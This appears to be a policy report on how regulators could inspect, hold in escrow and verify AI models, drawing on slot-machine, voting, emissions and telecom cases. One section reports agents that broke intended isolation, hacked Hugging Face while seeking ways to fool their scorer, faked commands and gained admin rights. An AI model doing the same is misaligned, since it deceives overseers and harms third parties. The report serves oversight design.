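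Remote access, which can range from black-box to de facto white-box, is cheaper and can continue for months. Nobody gets a copy of the file to take away, but a thief with an inspector's login can do everything the inspector could. Even the ability to query a model is worth stealing because, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, people can use it to imitate a frontier model or extract its training data. The provider can read all of the inspectors' requests in its logs, unless the regulator can have logging switched off, as the European Commission can.

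A third-party host can keep each side's secrets from the other. The provider delivers the weights, the inspector sends the tests, and the host returns the results. But this gives hackers one more company to attack. The host also sees both the model and the tests, so its contract should forbid it from telling the provider which tests the inspector ran. A host that the provider pays and can replace has a reason to please the provider. The regulator can avoid this by choosing the host itself and recovering the cost through a levy on providers.

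Providers want to watch inspectors mainly to stop them from copying the weights, but limiting the data that can leave the secure environment can also do much to prevent this. Heron's 400 billion weights take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, so copying them out at a limit of 1 gigabyte a day would take more than two years. Ordinary testing could continue, because the answers to 50,000 test questions, at about 4,000 characters each, total only 200 megabytes.

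The limit would restrict how much of Heron's internal calculations inspectors could take away. If Heron has 100 layers that each produce 16,000 numbers per token, a single answer of 1,000 tokens generates 3.2 gigabytes. Inspectors would have to analyse those numbers inside the environment and take out only the results. For most regulators, the best combination is probably deep remote access with a limit of this kind, plus visits to read code and interview staff.

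Under any of these arrangements, the inspector still relies on the provider for something, such as a complete set of logs. Brundage and colleagues grade audits partly by how much the auditor must take on trust. Level 1 is the best current practice, which they recommend as a baseline for frontier AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, which nobody can yet reach, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter.

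### Oracle and TikTok's source code

The US court record contains an unusually detailed plan for a third party to inspect software on a government's behalf. In August 2022, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned TikTok, offered a final agreement to American officials who feared that China could use the app to collect Americans' data or spread propaganda. David Newman, a senior official, described the agreement in a declaration that the Department of Justice (2024) filed in court.

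Oracle, an American software company, would store TikTok's source code and its American users' data on servers in the United States. ByteDance's engineers would send each update to "Dedicated Transparency Centers" run by Oracle, which would have to review it before it reached the American service. Only Oracle and a new American subsidiary of TikTok would deploy the finished program. A separate inspector, whom the government could reject, would check that they had followed the rules. If ByteDance blocked an inspection, or if anyone deployed unreviewed code, the government could order a temporary stop to downloads and updates.

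Oracle's control over deployment was a strength of the plan. Oracle would have reviewed the code and then helped deploy it from its own cloud, whereas an inspector who reads code in a provider's room has to check separately whether customers get the same code.

The two sides disagreed about whether Oracle could review the code. ByteDance had told officials in 2022 that the code had 2 billion lines, compared with about 50 million for Windows and 10 million for Zoom. Oracle estimated that a review would take three years even if the code didn't change, and ByteDance updated it regularly.

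TikTok's expert, Christopher Simkins, called the comparison misleading because the 2 billion lines included everything on TikTok's servers as well as the app. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines. The agreement gave Oracle 180 days for its first review, and Simkins thought this was feasible with standard methods. Reviewers would run automated scans, compare borrowed open-source code with the public originals, and read selected portions, with a list of all the modules to guide them. After the first review, they would need to examine only the changes. They would also run the finished program in a secure environment to see how it behaved.

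Some arithmetic helps reconcile the two accounts. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, eight hours a day, every day, reading 2 billion lines in 180 days would take about 3,500 reviewers. Reading the iPhone app in the same time would take 32 or 33. Oracle could have read the whole app but would have had to rely on scanners for most of the rest. Scanners are good at finding familiar kinds of mistakes but much worse at finding something a skilled engineer has hidden on purpose.

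Newman also argued that even a perfect review would not catch the misuse of "heating," in which TikTok's staff boosted a video by hand so that more people saw it. Viewers could not tell when this happened, and the code for heating is the same whether an employee promotes a new singer or the Chinese government's view of Taiwan. Simkins answered that every heating campaign would have an identification number and need the American subsidiary's approval, and that Oracle and other monitors would review the records. Those records would probably reveal more misuse than the code would, because they show what the staff did.

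Officials rejected the agreement largely because they didn't trust ByteDance to keep it and doubted that anyone could catch a violation. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would shut TikTok out of the American market unless ByteDance sold its business there. TikTok argued in court that Oracle's review was a less drastic alternative. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law that December, as did the Supreme Court a month later. The appeals court treated the adequacy of the review as "a matter of judgment, not of fact" and deferred to the government, so it never decided whether 180 days was enough.

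The eventual sale also provided for code review, but Oracle's role was less certain. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) assigned Oracle to independently monitor the safety of all TikTok's American operations. The deal closed in January 2026, and ByteDance licensed its recommendation algorithm to a new joint venture. According to an announcement carried by Silver Lake, one of the investors, the venture itself reviews the source code, "assisted by" Oracle.

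Senator Edward Markey (2026) wrote to Oracle in May asking whether its employees would review any code and whether anyone had finished reviewing what ByteDance originally licensed. Oracle had refused his staff's repeated requests for briefings. Markey also doubted that reviewers would catch malicious code hidden in an urgent security patch. Any regime that requires review before release has this problem, because holding back a patch leaves users exposed to a known flaw, while releasing it unreviewed gives an attacker a way around the review. The usual compromise is to release the patch at once and review it within days, with a tested way to reverse it.

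### Three researchers at OpenAI

The outside investigation of OpenAI in the summer of 2026 was much quicker and smaller. It concerned the agents that hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Nothing required the company to invite outside investigators. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not even trigger California's duty to report critical safety incidents, which the law defines narrowly.

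Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend any of them for release?
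- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of the test contribute? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

A regulator would also have wanted to ask about matters that the agreement left out. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* lists these, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended and how good the company's own investigation and planned fixes were. The period under study ended on 13 July, but agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that.

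The researchers received a copy of the message board that the agents had set up and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not query the main model, which ran about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI told the outside researchers that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

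Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they seem to have broken in mainly to look for clues about how to fool the program that scored them.

The investigation would have been much weaker if it had ended after two days, as planned. The researchers first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name. To check the larger set of transcripts,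 they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Any inspector who depends on a provider to select the evidence can use the same test.

The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each, too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the agents under investigation had run on the same model. It made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had lied to them. A statutory inspector should be able to use a model from a different developer. This would probably require a third party's secure environment, because few providers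 would send such transcripts to a competitor's servers.

The evidence was also open to tampering. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked, though only in small experiments. By 19 July agents had administrator rights over a system that ran the message board's software, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. A provider can reduce this risk by continuously sending logs to a separate company, where its own agents cannot reach them.

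OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. The researchers say that, apart from what they marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions. An inspector with a legal right to enter would not have this concern, because access would not depend on an invitation.

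Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach, although OpenAI says it also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the investigation had some level 2 access, such as internal records and interviews, but it did not include level 2's examination of the whole company. The main model stayed with OpenAI, so a regulator that wants to test it in 2028 will depend on OpenAI having kept the file and everything needed to run it.

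### How escrow works

In commercial escrow, a software supplier, its customer and an escrow agent sign a contract. Suppose a bank runs its branches on a small supplier's program and wants to be able to maintain it if the supplier fails. The contract lists what the supplier must deposit, how often it must update the deposit, which events entitle the bank to a copy, and what the bank may do with that copy. Without a licence to modify the code, the bank could do little with it. American bankruptcy law lets a customer keep its rights under such an agreement if the supplier goes bankrupt.

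A regulator has nothing to offer a provider in return for accepting these terms, so a statute would have to set them. Laws on voting machines have done so for years. California bars the use of a voting system until an exact copy of its vote-counting source code is in an approved escrow facility. North Carolina requires the manufacturer to deposit the source code, the finished program, the scripts that turn the code into the program, the software libraries and full documentation, including build instructions.

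When North Carolina's list of required deposits became law in 2005, Diebold, then a leading manufacturer of voting machines, objected that its machines ran on Microsoft Windows and that it had no right to deposit Microsoft's code. It failed to get an exemption in court and withdrew from the state. An AI provider would have the same difficulty with software from Nvidia or another chipmaker. A statute could let providers name the exact version of any component they don't own instead of depositing it, and require the regulator to obtain its own licence.

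Somebody has to test the deposit, because it may be useless. Escrow agents sell checks of increasing depth. In the cheapest, they confirm that the files are readable and match the list. In a deeper check, they build the program on a clean computer, using only what the supplier deposited. In the fullest, they run it and compare it with the customer's version. Building the program is a good way to find gaps, such as a library that existed only on one engineer's laptop.

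For voting systems that the US Election Assistance Commission certifies, a testing laboratory builds the program itself. It then sends an approved repository the source code, the finished program, their hashes, and images of the computer's disk before and after the build. Anyone who needs to repeat the build years later can start from the first disk image.

Deposits go out of date whenever the supplier releases a new version. Commercial contracts typically require a new deposit with each major release or at fixed intervals, and the customer has to make sure the supplier complies. In North Carolina, a voting machine manufacturer must notify the state of any change to the deposited material, and its chief executive must swear that the deposit matches the machines in use. Wilfully violating these requirements is a felony.

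The usual grounds for releasing the deposit are the supplier's bankruptcy or its failure to maintain the software. The customer tells the agent that one of these has happened, and the agent notifies the supplier, which commonly has about ten working days to object. The agent hands over the deposit unless the supplier objects, in which case an arbitrator or a court decides.

A regulator would need different grounds, such as a serious incident, evidence that the provider misreported a version, or the provider's closure. It would also need a faster procedure, because officials can't wait months to find out whether a model still in service is dangerous. A statute could give the provider two working days to object and a judge one week to rule. This would probably still satisfy the American rule that a business can get a neutral review before it faces a penalty.

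### Depositing a trillion-parameter model

Suppose Heron's developer releases a successor with a trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the file is 2 terabytes. It fits on an ordinary external hard drive and takes less than half an hour to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. But the weights alone are no more use than a bank's source code without the tools to build it. A usable deposit would include roughly the following.

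| Item | Approximate size | Why someone needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 terabytes | To compute the answers |
| Tokeniser, the file that splits text into tokens | A few megabytes | To turn questions into numbers and numbers into answers |
| Inference code, with the exact version of every library | Tens of gigabytes | To load and run the weights |
| Configuration: system prompt, settings, filters and tools | Kilobytes to tens of gigabytes, as some filters are models themselves | To reproduce the service that customers used |
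| Test questions with recorded answers and word probabilities | Megabytes | To confirm that the deposit works |
| Hardware specification | One page | To obtain suitable machines |

Hardware is the expensive part. A chip with 192 gigabytes of memory can hold less than a tenth of the weights, so the model needs at least 11 such chips. Since servers usually contain eight, the agent would need two servers, or 16 chips, with about 3 terabytes of memory in total. The extra terabyte leaves room for the conversations the model is processing. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size would need as much memory, because any of its parts might be used for the next token.

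If chips rented for $4 an hour each, the two servers would cost about $1,500 a day, so renting them for an occasional test makes more sense than buying them. Retraining the whole model would take at least 84 chips, because the usual method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 16 terabytes in total. If the provider wrote its inference code for chips of its own design, the agent might have to rent those chips from the provider or pay someone to rewrite the code.

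To test the deposit, the escrow agent loads the model on rented machines, runs the recorded questions and compares the results. The text may differ slightly even if nothing is wrong, because different chips add numbers in different orders and a tiny difference can change which word comes next. It is more reliable to check that the probabilities the model assigns to each word match within a small tolerance. The agent should repeat the test every year or two, since drivers and chips are discontinued over time.

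Even a complete deposit is not enough to recreate an incident, because the model's answer also depended on the conversation so far and on any documents or tools it had used. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that much of this evidence exists only briefly, and advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived material first. They also recommend preserving logs and document stores alongside fixed versions of the configuration. For Heron's successor, the provider could deposit the weights once per version and send configuration changes automatically as they happen, since most of these changes are a few kilobytes.

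### Depositing the weights or only a hash

A regulator could instead store only a hash of the weights.

| | Weights and supporting files | Hash only |
|---|---|---|
| Can the regulator confirm that a file produced later is the registered version? | Yes | Yes |
| Can anyone run the version if the provider has deleted it? | Yes | No |
| What could a thief take? | The model | Nothing useful |
| Continuing cost | Guarded storage and regular tests | Almost none |

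A hash is enough as long as the provider keeps the file and hands it over when the regulator asks. A statute can make this more likely by requiring providers to keep every released version for a fixed period and by setting the penalty for losing one higher than any likely penalty for what it might reveal. Otherwise, a provider in trouble might prefer to delete the file and pay the penalty for losing it. A retention duty still fails if the provider goes bankrupt, or if an intruder or one of the provider's own agents destroys the file.

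Depositing the weights solves those problems but creates another copy to guard. If one agent held the deposits of every frontier developer, it would be a prime target for foreign intelligence services. Encryption helps if the agent stores the encrypted file and a different body, such as a court, holds the key. The agent would have to test the model before encrypting it and record the hashes of both the original and the encrypted file. Otherwise nobody would know whether the deposit contained a working model until someone needed it.

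For most registered models, a hash and a retention duty are enough. Full deposits make more sense for models involved in serious incidents, for versions that a provider is about to withdraw from critical uses such as hospitals, and for frontier developers whose finances look weak.

No major AI law, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and China's measures on generative AI, requires a provider to deposit code or weights with an escrow agent. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years, but this does not include a working copy of each old version. Some companies keep old models by choice. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A regulator could not rely on that promise if Anthropic closed, and it covers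 only the weights, not the inference code and configuration needed to run the models as customers did.

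## How type approval checks conventional software

An inspector who has read a program's source code still needs to know that the public is using the same program. Gambling regulators have worked on this problem for decades, because a small hidden change to a slot machine could earn someone a lot of money. They use a chain of checks from the manufacturer's source code to the machine on the casino floor. American voting systems go through a similar process.

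### A slot machine's path to approval

Suppose a licensed manufacturer wants to sell a slot machine called Tin Lantern in Nevada. It first hires a private laboratory that the state has registered, such as Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), one of the largest. According to GLI's *Submit New Software*, the manufacturer sends the complete source code, the finished program, the payout calculations, a list of the symbols on each reel and a program for testing the random number generator, which produces the unpredictable numbers that determine the result of each spin.

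The laboratory can check the payout calculations on paper. Say Tin Lantern has three reels with 20 symbols each, so a spin has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 equally likely results. One result pays 2,000 credits, 27 pay 100 credits and 300 pay 8 credits. A player who bet one credit per spin and got each result once would get back 2,000 + 2,700 + 2,400 = 7,100 credits, or 88.75 percent of the amount bet. The minimum under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) is 75 percent.

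Reviewers then read the code to see whether it follows those calculations. *Gaming Device Control Programs*, a standard from Ontario's gambling regulator, AGCO, requires them to trace the code from the request for a random number to the decision on the outcome. Even a perfect random number generator doesn't protect players if a later line of code turns some jackpots into near misses. GLI (2016) also analyses the generator's output statistically, which can reveal, for example, that one number comes up too often.

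A slot machine runs machine instructions, which a program called a compiler produces from the source code. These instructions are very hard for a person to read, and a dishonest manufacturer could show reviewers one version of the code and compile another. In the simplest case, GLI compiles the reviewed code itself and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the manufacturer's file. If the hashes match, the manufacturer's file contains what the reviewed code produces. In Nevada, the laboratory must attest that the reviewed code "successfully produced materially identical software" to the version it tested. The word "materially" allows for some differences, because compiling the same code twice can produce slightly different files, but somebody has to judge which differences are harmless.

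The laboratory's report lists a hash of every relevant file as it will appear on an installed machine. Nevada still uses SHA-1, an older method than SHA-256. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, created two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A manufacturer could exploit this weakness by preparing both files in advance, so a new regime should use SHA-256. A casino that wants to alter someone else's approved program is a less realistic threat, because nobody has found a practical way to match the hash of an existing file.

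The manufacturer then applies to the Gaming Control Board. It pays a deposit of at least $13,000 and explains how the machine meets each rule, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026). The Board can ask for two working machines and take them apart. Its engineers write a report on how the machine works, and the manufacturer has 15 business days to correct the report or certify, under penalty of perjury, that it is accurate. This makes it difficult to claim later that officials misunderstood the design. If Tin Lantern works differently from the certified description, the Board can revoke its approval.

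The Board may also require a trial in a casino for up to 180 days. The manufacturer can't change the machine during the trial without permission, and its staff can't play it. A manufacturer can skip the trial if at least ten of the machines have already run for 30 days somewhere with similar standards.

### Checking the machine on the casino floor

Once Tin Lantern is in a casino, the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require the machine to verify its programs whenever it powers up, resets or has its door opened, and to block any program that fails. If a central server runs the game, the server must check its programs at least once every 24 hours and keep the results for 90 days.

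Inspectors can also request a hash. The Missouri Gaming Commission's *Mo. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 45-5.192* requires machines to provide one within 20 minutes, without a restart, through a port inside the locked cabinet. In Ontario, AGCO requires machines to send hashes to a central monitoring system on request, so officials don't have to visit each machine.

In these checks, the machine calculates its own hash, so a rigged program could store the correct hash and return it whenever an inspector asks. Nevada and Missouri use HMAC, a method that mixes a key into the calculation. If the inspector chooses a new key for each visit, a stored hash will not match. The inspector needs a copy of the approved file to calculate the correct hash, which is another reason for a regulator to hold one in escrow.

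A more careful cheat would keep a spare copy of the approved program on the machine, calculate the hash from that copy and run something else. Nevada requires machines to search their storage for programs that should not be there, but this check also relies on the machine's own software. An inspector can avoid relying on that software by removing the storage and reading it on a separate computer.

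For games of skill, a regulator can't work out from the code alone how much a machine will pay out, because that depends on how well people play. Nevada therefore requires these machines to compare their actual payback with the theoretical figure every 10,000 games, and to stop if the two differ by more than 4 percentage points three times in a row. This rule wouldn't suit Tin Lantern, because luck alone would typically move its payback over 10,000 games by about 23 percentage points, mostly because of variation in how often someone won the 2,000-credit prize.

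### Changing an approved machine

A manufacturer needs new approval to change a control program, meaning any software that affects whether a player wins. Artwork and sound are usually exempt, so the manufacturer can redraw Tin Lantern's background without new approval. In an emergency, the Board's chair can orally approve a fix for cheating or a malfunction, but the manufacturer must then file a written request within 15 days.

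Nevada is more flexible with online gambling systems. A manufacturer can release some minor updates as soon as it has notified the Board, if they don't affect the functions that the Board regulates. Other small changes need the Board's approval, but neither kind of update needs laboratory certification before release. The manufacturer has 180 days to obtain it, and until then people may be gambling on software that no laboratory has examined. The manufacturer also decides, at least at first, which updates are minor enough to qualify.

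### The trusted build for voting systems

When a laboratory compiles a slot machine's code, it is checking the manufacturer's file, and that file is what goes to the casino. For voting systems, the laboratory's own build becomes the official program. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) calls this a "trusted build". The EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual, Version 3.0* describes the steps:

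1. The laboratory finishes its review of the source code and records a hash of every module.
2. It completely erases a computer, installs the tools needed to compile the code, and records a hash of that setup.
3. It confirms that none of the hashes have changed, then compiles the code and records the hashes of the finished program.
4. It makes installation disks and installs the program on the voting system before testing ends.

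The manufacturer may watch, but the laboratory controls the computer. Once the laboratory has finished, nobody may make another "final" build.

Compiling on a clean computer matters because an attacker can alter a program while it is being compiled. Hackers did this to SolarWinds, an American company that makes network management software. They broke into its build system and added malicious code to an update that about 18,000 customers installed in 2020. They didn't change the stored source code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malicious code. If a laboratory had compiled the same source code on a clean computer, its file would have differed from the one SolarWinds released.

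A trusted build also removes the need to judge whether two files are "materially" identical, because every polling station should have exact copies of one file. Election officials check this with tools that the manufacturer must supply. A common one is a disk that starts the voting computer without using its installed software and calculates the hashes of the installed files. Because the voting program isn't running, it can't falsify the result, as a rigged slot machine could. But officials have to take the computer out of use to run the check.

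The EAC's certificate covers only the exact configuration the laboratory tested, and any change the EAC has not authorised voids the certificate. The user manual must warn election officials about this.

### Who pays the laboratory

In both industries the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, which could give it influence over the results. To limit this influence, the EAC's *VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) bars laboratories from accepting fees that depend on the result and requires them to get special permission to test in a building that the manufacturer controls. It also generally bars manufacturers from changing laboratories during testing, so that they can't leave a strict one when the results look bad.

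Nevada bars its laboratories from helping to design the products they test. A laboratory that hires someone from a manufacturer must, for a year, keep that person away from products they worked on there. The Board can enter a laboratory at any time.

These rules make it hard to buy a single favourable report, but laboratories still want repeat business. A regulator could assign the laboratory, as it could assign the host for an AI inspection, but laboratories would then no longer compete for customers, and the regulator would have to make sure they still worked quickly.

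### What the chain proves and what it assumes

Each check relies on an assumption, but if every check works, an official can confirm that a particular machine in a casino runs the program the reviewers read.

| Check | What it shows | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | The program does what its documents describe | The reviewers understood every part that matters |
| Laboratory and field tests | The program behaves properly under test | The tests resemble ordinary use |
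| Independent build | The finished program came from the reviewed code | The compiler adds nothing of its own |
| Recorded hash | Which file the regulator approved | Nobody can make a different file with the same hash |
| Check in the field | This machine holds the approved file | The machine, or the inspector's tool, reports truthfully |

The assumption about compilers could fail. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, describes a compiler that secretly added a back door to a login program whose source code was clean. It also added the same behavior to any new compiler it compiled. If a laboratory and a manufacturer both used this compiler, their hashes would match even though both programs contained the back door.

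David Wheeler, a computer scientist, later developed a defence. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the source code again, and compares the final file with the suspect compiler. If the two are identical, the suspect compiler contains nothing that its source code doesn't explain, unless the unrelated compiler has the same trick. Most laboratories could take the simpler precaution of getting the compiler directly from its publisher instead of from the manufacturer.

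The first two assumptions in the table are harder to check, because a hash cannot show that a reviewer understood a program or that a test was realistic.

### Hot Lotto and the trusted insider

Several American states ran the Hot Lotto lottery together through the Multi-State Lottery Association. Eddie Tipton, the association's information security director, was responsible for the software that generated its random numbers, according to GGB News' *Lottery Rigging Case Reaches Iowa Supreme Court*. The software was certified, but Tipton had rigged it. The Gazette reported that he tampered with the random number generators in computers he provided to several states. His code let him predict the winning numbers on three days of the year, according to Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*. He and his associates bought and claimed winning tickets from 2005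 to 2011. In 2017 he pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to rigging a $2 million jackpot.

Statistical tests had very little chance of catching this. A laboratory that collected numbers on a randomly chosen day had a 3 in 365 chance of choosing a rigged one. On any other day, it could have collected a billion numbers without finding anything wrong. To catch the fraud, testers would have had to suspect that the date mattered and set the computer's clock to each day of the year. Even that might have failed, because the rigged code also depended on other conditions. Reading the code would have been a better method, since a random number generator has no good reason to work differently on three particular dates.

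If the rigged code was already in the version that the laboratory certified, the reviewers missed it. If it was added afterwards, the hashes of the installed files would have changed, and someone other than Tipton needed to check them. To guard against both possibilities, an approval regime should have reviewers look specifically for code that depends on dates or other unusual conditions, and should not let the same person write software, install it and vouch for its security. Nevada applies this principle to server-based games by requiring at least two people to take part before anyone can get administrator access.

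The investigation also depended on old equipment. Sophos' *Forensics uncover how brothers rigged the lottery* (2016) reports that investigators knew Tipton had stored self-deleting software on a thumb drive. Such software leaves little evidence behind, but they were able to examine a computer that had drawn the winning numbers for a suspect Wisconsin jackpot in 2007. An escrow agent's copy of the approved program could not have replaced that computer as evidence, because it would only have shown what the computer was supposed to be running. A regulator should therefore require operators to keep an image of the software actually in use, at least for high-stakes systems.

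### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated using software that detected when a car was being tested. The cars on the road ran the same program as the cars in the laboratory, so comparing hashes would not have exposed the cheating.

Emissions laboratories put a car on rollers and drive it through a published schedule of speeds. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University instead tested three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, had commissioned the work, expecting it to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen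 Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed the roller test at the California air regulator's laboratory.

The third car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed within the limit. This made the results much harder to dismiss, because it showed that the equipment worked and that a diesel could keep its emissions low on the road.

The measurements did not explain why the Volkswagens polluted so much. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the fraud in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the fraudulent software.

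In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) later explained how the cheating worked. They obtained the firmware, the software built into the engine's controller, and studied it along with leaked technical documents. The firmware tracked how far the car had travelled since the engine started and compared this with the distance expected at each point in the official tests. Some versions also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel, since a car on rollers goes straight. As soon as the journey stopped matching a test, the controller could reduce the pollution controls. The documents described this function as part of noise control and called it the "acoustic condition".

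The researchers then wrote a program to search for the same pattern in other firmware. It examined about 900 versions and found possible cheating code in more than 400 of them, covering eight years. The researchers also found a simpler method in the Fiat 500X, made by another company. The car cleaned its exhaust less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The standard European laboratory test lasted just under 20 minutes.

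Access to the source code from the start would have helped regulators, but a reviewer in 2010 would have had to be suspicious of a function labelled as noise control, in one of many programs awaiting approval. Contag and colleagues knew what to look for because road tests had already exposed the fraud, and those tests needed no source code or cooperation from Volkswagen. The case supports the AI Act's rule that authorities test a high-risk system before they demand its source code, provided that the tests are realistic.

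Europe had started work on road testing before the scandal because its researchers had noticed that diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. Since September 2017, new car models have also had to pass a 90- to 120-minute test on public roads, covering city, country and motorway driving. The route and traffic vary, so a program can't simply compare the journey with a stored schedule. At first, a new diesel could emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams, but regulators later reduced this allowance. Manufacturers must also tell the authorities about software that changes the pollution controls in particular conditions.

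Another European law, which has applied since September 2020, added checks on cars already on sale. Each country must test at least one car for every 40,000 newly registered there the year before, so a country with 2.8 million registrations must test 70. The European Commission can also test cars, and can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. Approval authorities can demand access to any software and algorithms they consider necessary. The law covers type approval for vehicles generally, including self-driving ones.

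A manufacturer could still write software that detects signs of a road test, such as the extra weight of the measuring equipment. The regulator's best protection is to test cars it has bought or borrowed from ordinary owners, at times the manufacturer doesn't know about. AI regulators have a similar problem with models that detect tests, and may find it harder to make a test look like ordinary use.

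### Huawei and the code that could not be matched

British phone companies began installing equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, in the 2000s. Officials worried that China's government might use it for spying or sabotage. In 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre near Oxford, where staff with British security clearance could examine its source code. Huawei employed the staff and paid for the centre, but from 2014 a board led by a senior British cyber security official oversaw the work and published annual reports.

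In 2018 the oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the risks from Huawei's equipment. In 2019 it explained that the centre could not be confident that Huawei had built the software in British networks from the source code the centre examined. Because Huawei's build process was faulty, inspectors could not reliably compile the code and get the same files.

Two builds of the same code can fail to match for innocent reasons. The compiler may stamp the date and time into the file, or process the modules in a different order on a different computer. If Huawei compiled a program on Monday and the inspectors compiled the same code on Tuesday, the date stamp alone could change the hash. Developers can remove such differences by creating a "reproducible build", so that anyone with the same code, tools and instructions gets an identical file. This takes patience but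 no secret knowledge, and the volunteers who maintain Debian, a free operating system, have done it for most of its thousands of software packages.

Huawei's code was also untidy. The board's 2019 report described software for one mobile base station that contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. An inspector who found a flaw in one copy would have had to work out which copies the running equipment used. British officials did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects. But such disorder could hide deliberate tampering, because an inspector who expects builds to differ has no reason to suspect that tampering caused a difference.

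The inspections still helped find problems. In 2018, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, who could ask Huawei to fix them. A flaw in the source code was probably also in the running equipment. But finding no flaw did not show that the equipment was safe, because without a matching build, inspectors could not be sure it ran the code they had inspected.

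The board's later reports recorded successful matches for some products, but by then the government was losing interest in the method. In July 2020 it told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that new American sanctions would force Huawei to replace many of its chips, and officials doubted they could manage the security of the redesigned products.

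Britain's main difficulty was that inspectors looked for a match only after millions of people were already using the equipment to make phone calls, and nobody could switch it off while Huawei improved its build process. Nevada requires the build to match before a slot machine can go on the casino floor, so a manufacturer that can't produce a match can't sell the machine. A regulator should therefore require proof of a match before approval, through either a trusted build or a reproducible one. AI models have the same matching problem, so the provider should have to show how it will prove a match before the regulator pays anyone to inspect the code or weights.

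## Checking that the model in service is the registered one

A regulator that has approved Heron needs to know whether Heron is the model the public is using. Casinos and polling stations check their software by comparing the hash of the installed file with the hash of the approved one. This check is less reliable for an AI model. It is also harder for outsiders to do, because the file is usually on the provider's servers and they can see only the model's answers.

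### Two errors of a weights hash

Heron stores each of its 400 billion weights in two bytes. Its developer could halve the memory Heron needs by rounding every weight to fit in one byte, a technique called quantisation. The new file would fail the hash check, but customers might never notice the change. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three small models with their one-byte copies. For two of them, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, none of the paper's three statistical tests could reliably tell the copy from the original.

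A hash check that rejects a nearly identical copy of a model can also pass a model that has lost its safeguards, because a new system prompt can change the service a great deal without changing the hash of the weights. The same paper tested secretly added system prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety rules, and in all six cases its new test was the best of the three at detecting the change.

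A registered identity therefore has to cover more than one file. It should include:

- a hash of every weights file in service, with each lower-precision copy listed as a version of the same model
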